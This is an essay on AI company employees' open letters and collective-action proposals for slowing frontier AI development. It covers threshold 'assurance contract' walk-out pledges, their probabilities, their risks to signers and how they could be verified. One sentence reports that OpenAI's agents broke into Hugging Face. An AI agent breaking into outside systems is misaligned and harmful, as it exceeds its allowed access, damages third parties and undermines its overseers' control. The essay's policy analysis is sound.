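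The request will be hard to check because "support" could mean a treaty negotiation, a research grant or a supportive sentence in a summit communiqué, and it has no deadline. In the two months before the letter, Washington had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models and OpenAI to stagger the release of another, but those measures controlled who could use finished models, and the signatories wanted tools for pacing their development. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September does not meet the request either, because it is an arrangement with American firms and the signatories asked for an international effort.

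### Why nobody promised anything

| Letter | Who had to act | Signatures | Anonymous | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided" (February) | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | About 900 | About half of the first 450 | Mostly rank and file |
| Letter to Pichai (April) | Google's chief executive | More than 600 | About a third | More than 20 directors and vice presidents |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | US government | 1,134 at launch | 24% | A chief executive, co-founders and chief scientists |

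Fear partly explains why the signers made no promises. An employee who hides her name from her employer when she signs a request is unlikely to announce that she may stop work. But Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the July letter, and although some of their staff signed anonymously, hundreds of others there signed openly. Those who signed openly could have added a promise at little further risk, so something else must have held them back.

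The share of staff who sign also matters. In 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed a threat to leave. About 1% of OpenAI's staff signed the February letter, and about 0.3% of staff at Google's parent company signed the April letter. A threat to quit from so few would have had little force unless they included people the company could not replace. But *Why I left Google DeepMind* observes that nobody, not even a chief scientist, can "constantly get what you want by threatening to quit".

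A promise would also have reduced the number of people who signed the July letter, because the signatories wanted different things. In their public comments, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague Dylan Moore thought that the United States should keep its lead and avoid slowing while competitors advance. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned. All three can agree that somebody should design a way to slow AI development, but they would not have agreed on when to stop work.

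Mowshowitz thinks the organisers got about as much content as they could without losing important names. He reprints criticism from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complains that the letter understates the danger. Soares objects, for example, to the opening claim that a better future is "not guaranteed", when experts are arguing over whether AI has a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation. He is right that the phrase is weak. But the mild wording still helped, because a senator will find it harder to dismiss a chief scientist's admission that AI progress may outrun human control than a stronger warning from someone outside the industry.

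The signatories say that no company can slow down alone. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by not holding back, whatever the others do. The Elsevier boycott had the same problem. On this view, a government or some other body with power over all the companies has to hold them to a joint slowdown.

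That is a good reason not to promise a long unilateral halt but, as with the pause letter, a much weaker reason to promise nothing. The signatories could have promised to accept the pacing tools once they existed, or to give inspectors the records needed to test them, and neither promise would have given a rival an advantage. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

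The argument also fits the two earlier letters badly. Anthropic had shown that one company can refuse the Pentagon by itself, but it could not stop another company from taking its place, as OpenAI did within hours. An engineer who refuses alone can be replaced too, which is why some people have proposed a collective walk-out that begins only if enough others join.

### An executive's signature

Executives who sign a letter to the government have a great deal of power to do what it asks, unlike engineers, who have little. An executive's signature can be interpreted in two ways.

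On a generous reading, the employees are well-placed witnesses because they see models in training, before outsiders do. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that every month the models do more of the work, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had "significantly increased our rate of progress". Zhao wrote that the leading labs are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure. AI companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but much less interest in asking Washington for a means of slowing AI development that it could later use on them. The request is therefore more believable than the claims about how capable the models are.

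Executives might still welcome a slowdown that restricted others more than their own companies, and several signatories worried about this. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI "into a few hands". Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposes regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

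The less generous reading is that signing the letter moves responsibility from the company to the government. If nobody has built the tools by 2028, Amodei and Pachocki can say that they asked, and the failure will count against Washington. Yet companies can do more alone than the letter implies. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, which it did without a treaty. Pausing for some weeks to repair a security failure is much easier to survive than spending a year behind a competitor. But Mowshowitz, who admires the letter, also thinks that each company spends far less on safety than would be good for its own business. If he is right, competition does not excuse them from spending more.

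Amodei may sincerely believe that the race is dangerous and also find it convenient that someone else has to end it. His signature is good evidence of the belief, but judging whether he finds it convenient requires looking at how he has used the powers he already holds, such as deciding how many people work on safety, what the company tells outsiders and who may inspect its models.

OpenAI helped draft the letter, which slightly favours the less generous reading, because a company that helps write a demand can easily keep its own obligations out of it. But if the letter had committed OpenAI to anything, it would have been a company policy, and staff at Anthropic and Google would have had no reason to sign it.

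### From asking to committing

DeepMind's UK staff have begun to move from petitions towards withholding their work. More than 100 DeepMind employees had already signed an internal letter demanding that nobody use the company's research or models for weapons development or autonomous targeting, according to The Next Web. As part of a union drive, UK staff have also asked for a right to refuse work on moral grounds and discussed research strikes.

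The request for a right to refuse is still a petition, because Google has to grant it, but the right would make individual promises much easier to keep. At present, a DeepMind engineer who promises never to work on military projects may have to resign to keep that promise, as some industrial physicists might have had to if they had taken the Star Wars pledge in 1985. With the right in her contract, she could keep both the promise and her job. She would also have somewhat less reason to fear retaliation, since she would be using a term her employer had agreed to.

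Outsiders could learn whether Google had granted the right by reading the contract or a union agreement. Learning how often anyone used it would be much harder unless the union published a yearly count, which it could do without naming anybody.

Talk of a strike becomes a pledge only when named people, or a union after a ballot, say they will stop specific work on a set date or if Google takes a specific action. The wording would need some care, because a strike by researchers is less visible than one by train drivers. A researcher can spend a week thinking about a problem at home, and the company may not notice a strike until a paper fails to appear. An outsider would want to know which projects the strikers had left and for how long.

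Among company leaders, the change came in September, when Anthropic promised to admit embedded outside evaluators, people from other organisations who would work inside the company and examine its models. OpenAI said it would match the promise. Neither company needed the US government's permission or a rival's agreement. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and has some awkward conversations, but it can keep training at full speed, so the prisoner's dilemma does not justify delay.

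These are corporate promises, so they don't bind the staff who signed in July. They do affect how to read the executives' signatures, because Anthropic's promise partly answers the charge that its leaders only wanted someone else to act. OpenAI's promise is a little weaker, since "match" could mean that OpenAI owes only as much as Anthropic delivers. If Anthropic admitted two evaluators for a month and showed them very little, OpenAI could do the same and claim to have kept its word.

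The promises would be fairly simple to check if the companies cooperated. Each company would have to name the evaluators' organisation, give the date they started and say what they can see, including whether they can examine unreleased models. It matters even more whether the evaluators can publish without the company's approval. If they need approval, they can confirm that they work on site, but outsiders would hear about a dangerous result only if the company chose to release it.

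## Pledges that take effect only if enough others sign

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes that each signatory promise to stop building AI models only if enough people at every leading company make the same promise. An employee who promises to stop on her own risks losing her job from the day she makes the promise, and her company may hire someone else to do the work. The proposal would postpone that risk until enough others had signed.

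### Refusing alone

The main argument against refusing alone is that someone else will do the work. Suppose an engineer who worries about AI leaves the team that trains her company's largest models, and the company gives her job to the next-best candidate. If he is nearly as good, training is delayed by a few weeks. If he also worries less than she did, she has given up her salary and made things slightly worse, because the team has lost the person most likely to object when a test goes badly.

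In *Against SURA* (his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), Alexander (2026) makes a related case against safety-minded staff quitting as a group. He would prefer a global pause, but if the race continues, he wants the leading companies to have good alignment teams, which try to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Those companies could then use any lead they have to do safety research before their rivals catch up. Staff who had already quit would not be there to help, and Alexander thinks quitting does almost nothing to make a global pause more likely.

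Who replaces a departing employee matters most when the job is safety. In the autumn of 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest, and how candid the next reports are depends on who replaced him. An engineer who makes training run faster writes much the same code whether or not she is worried about AI. The argument for staying also conveniently gives employees a moral reason to keep very well-paid jobs. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto describes employees who go to work believing that "without them, AI will kill us".

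However, the next-best candidate may not exist. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, values good AI researchers at tens of millions of dollars each and calls them "nearly irreplaceable". A company that loses one probably has to hire from a competitor, which then has its own vacancy, so the industry is still one researcher short. This is much less true of researchers who are not among the best. The post also warns that AI could start making researchers obsolete within a year, so the argument may not hold for long.

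Leaving can also persuade people. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives. His post had 140 million views by the next day, according to Alberto. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes employees at several companies urging their executives that week to pause development. Coxon's resignation was not the only cause, because staff had been alarmed since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Later resignations may attract less attention. Robinson, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, conceded that resigning to sound the alarm had become "something of a cliché".

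Companies may still care when the public has stopped paying attention. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks they are scared that staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. The LessWrong proposal suggests that the public may take researchers' decision to stay as evidence that the risks cannot be very serious.

Some people refuse work because they do not want to be the ones doing it, whatever their refusal achieves. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers George a job researching them and adds that the man who will otherwise get it would work with more zeal. If only consequences count, George should accept, but Williams thought this left out George's integrity. The argument that someone else will do the work anyway does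 not answer George's objection, because it concerns only the effects of refusing. A pledge that takes effect only if enough others sign does not help someone like George either, because work he thinks wrong is still wrong while he waits for them.

### Promises with a threshold

An assurance contract is a promise that binds nobody until enough people have made it. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target by a deadline.

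Suppose a researcher would gladly give up six months' pay for an industry-wide halt but thinks that stopping alone would achieve nothing. If too few others sign, she loses nothing by signing, because she keeps working. If her signature is the one that reaches the threshold, signing gets her a halt that she values more than the lost pay. But if enough others have already signed, she does better not to sign, because the halt will happen anyway and she can keep her salary. An assurance contract therefore removes the fear of stopping alone, but it still gives her a reason to let others stop in her place.

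When Leo Gao of OpenAI signed "Pacing the Frontier", he wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). A threshold pledge deals with this fear of stopping alone because it takes effect only if enough others sign. It is not addressed to anyone, so nobody can end it by giving way, as KAIST's president and OpenAI's board did with the demands made of them.

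Companies could make such a promise to one another. In one version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, developers agree to pause under certain conditions and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended the meeting. But The Irish Times also reports that companies fear such an agreement could raise antitrust concerns.

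Employees may have more freedom than companies to make conditional pledges. An Astral Codex Ten post imagines Altman ordering his researchers to build a "looped transformer", a design whose workings are harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. The OpenAI staff ask organised employees at Anthropic whether they would strike if their own company built one. If they would, the two groups have an assurance contract covering that design, and both can refuse to build it without giving the other company a lead. The post argues that deals between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies, but admits that this example may be on the border of legality. The agreement would also leave Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek free to build looped transformers.

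### The May 2026 proposal

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests a much larger version, covering seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The pledge would take effect only once "at least N employees from each of the frontier AI labs" had signed it. In that case, each signatory promises to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months. The author does not specify N or K.

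The idea came partly from what the author calls the mirror life moratorium. Mirror life would consist of cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural cells, which immune systems might fail to recognise. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such cells, argued in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria and that funders should not fund the attempt. Their article is mostly a petition, and the researchers who dropped their own projects did not wait for a set number of others to do the same. They did not need to, because few laboratories were trying, none was close to succeeding, and nobody was earning money from mirror bacteria. The episode shows that scientists will sometimes give up work they pioneered, but it did not test the mechanism the LessWrong author has in mind.

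The first step would be to survey employees of the seven labs on whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them. Earlier surveys covered researchers' beliefs but not what they were prepared to do about them. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 73% reported substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled bioweapons. The author thinks the new survey would need approval from an ethics board, because respondents could lose their jobs over their answers, and so would need a university or research organisation as a partner.

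If enough people seemed willing, organisers would build a secure website. Pledgers would give their real names and prove where they worked, and the organisers would keep the names secret unless every lab reached N pledges. Until then, the public would see only a running count for each lab, with the labs' names removed.

Pledgers could also withdraw, especially if they left the lab where they had signed. The author calls this "a minor logistical issue", but it could undo the scheme. Everyone can see from the running count when the threshold is close, which helps them plan but also shows anyone with second thoughts when to withdraw. If ten people at one lab had signed to show concern, never expecting to walk out, they would withdraw as the total approached 100. Barring withdrawals during, say, the two weeks before the count closes would help.

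The wording needs work as well. Signatories say they "will agree to" walk away, which strictly promises only a later agreement. The threshold counts "employees", so a hundred recruiters and lawyers could trigger it even if none of them worked on models. The sentence also sets no deadline for stopping work after the trigger. The author would let signatories take holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come in and refuse to do anything except safety work. That flexibility would attract more signatures but make the promise harder to check.

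### The smallest group decides

To illustrate the public count, the author gives 27 pledges at one lab, 98 at another and 125 at a third. If N is 100, the pledge has no effect, despite 250 signatures across the three labs, because the first lab is 73 short and the second is two short. The 25 extra signatures at the third lab don't count toward the shortfalls at the other two. With these counts, the pledge would take effect only if N were 27 or lower and each of the other four labs had at least N signatures.

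So a lab where few people sign can stop the pledge from taking effect at the other six. Its managers could do this deliberately, for example by telling staff that signing would end their careers. Hiding the labs' names makes it harder to single one out for pressure, but it also keeps sympathetic outsiders from learning where they need to recruit.

Suppose each of the seven labs has an 80% chance of reaching its threshold, independently of the others. The chance that all seven do is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. For the overall chance to be 50%, each lab would need about a 91% chance. If six labs had an 80% chance and the seventh only 20%, the overall chance would fall to about 5%.

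The labs' results would not really be independent, because people who saw the counts rising elsewhere would be more willing to sign. If all seven labs succeeded or failed together, the chance of all of them succeeding would be the full 80%. But 80% is generous for some of them. All but 18 of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's launch-day copy of "Pacing the Frontier" worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, so xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek had at most 18 between them. Staff in China had little reason to sign a request to Washington, but that does not explain the low number from xAI. Even Meta, with 62, would have missed a threshold of 100, although signing that letter required almost no sacrifice.

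Dropping the two Chinese labs would raise the chance from 21% to about 33%, but those labs could then keep working. A commenter on the proposal estimated how long a lab outside the agreement would take to catch up, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In May the leading model scored 160 and Meta's best scored 155. The leaders' score was rising by 13.6 points a year, which put Meta about four and a half months behind. The commenter estimated that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to sign. A pledge that covers fewer labs would therefore need a shorter pause, K.

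### Why people might not sign

Signatories who walk out against a manager's wishes could lose their jobs, and some do not have the savings to go without pay for several months. Astral Codex Ten explains that under American law, companies may not fire people for striking over working conditions, though they can hire replacements during the strike. Workers who strike over anything else lose this protection. The end of the world probably does not count as a working condition, because it would harm everyone else just as much. AI that automates research might count, since it threatens the researchers' own jobs.

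Foreign staff risk more. People on an H-1B visa, which ties a skilled worker to an employer, have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their job. Roughly two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, mostly in China and India, according to figures from Marco Polo's Global AI Talent Tracker, as cited in the proposal. Some of them have since become citizens or permanent residents. Researchers in China could face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing a job.

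Verification makes retaliation more likely. Organisers have to check that each pledger works at one of the labs, or a few pranksters could trigger the pledge with false names like those added to the 2023 pause letter. But the author doubts that there is a "zero-risk way to authenticate a work email address", since the employer may be watching the inbox. If the database leaked before the threshold was reached, everyone on it would be exposed without enough co-signers to protect them. Staff have some reason to worry. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of leaking, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the accusations now seem to be false.

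Others may decline to sign because they do not expect a walk-out to slow progress. The same commenter raised the possibility that progress depends more on resources than on researchers, because what matters most is the size of the model, the quality of its training data and how much experience it gets. If so, a lab could keep training larger models with its existing methods while some of its staff stayed at home. The author replied that, by general consensus, labs still need their researchers, but agreed that researchers may not matter this much for long.

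For now, a walk-out by a hundred OpenAI employees could probably delay a model, but only if they were the right people. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to press reports, so a hundred would be about 2%. Losing the hundred who design its training runs would put OpenAI in serious trouble, while losing a hundred from across the company might have little effect. A threshold guarantees each signatory that others will stop too, but not that enough will stop to delay a model. Raising the threshold to 1,000 would make a delay more likely if the pledge took effect, but the pledge would be much less likely to take effect.

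### What record it would leave

Nobody appears to have launched such a pledge for AI. The author could not lead it and offered the idea to anyone who wanted it. Staff have since organised in other ways, notably through the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which The Irish Times describes as helping workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". When Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced it in September, she encouraged those who stayed to ask how to use their leverage. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on the general public to walk out on 20 October 2026. It set a date but no minimum number of participants, so anyone who joined risked being nearly alone.

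Until the threshold is reached, a threshold pledge would record only stated willingness to stop work. Outsiders would see a number for each unnamed lab and have to trust the organisers to count honestly. The number would still be better evidence than another petition, because each pledger has accepted some risk of having to walk out. Some AI workers joked to The New York Times' sources that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, but few of them would lose count of promises to stop work.

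The author thinks a failed pledge would be useful too, because researchers' reluctance to act would undermine the case for letting the industry regulate itself. That is optimistic, since an official who saw 27 signatures at a company of several thousand could as easily conclude that the other employees did not think the danger was serious. The survey would help by recording why people refused, which would distinguish those who refused because of a visa from those who think the risk is small.

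After the trigger, the organisers would publish the names, and outsiders could check each person's conduct. The pledge would also have an end date, which most promises to refrain from something lack. If K were six, an auditor could judge everyone except late starters about half a year later. Sabbaticals and resignations would be fairly easy to confirm. It would be much harder to check people who kept working at their labs and claimed to be doing only safety work, because a lab's internal records are private and some safety research also makes models more capable. Each signatory could make this easier by saying publicly, on the first day, which project they had left and what they would do instead.

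It would also be unusually easy to tell whether the promise had changed anything. If several hundred people at seven rival companies stopped the same work within days of the trigger, it would probably not be a coincidence. But the audit would miss anyone who withdrew just before the trigger, unless the organisers also published how many people had withdrawn and when.
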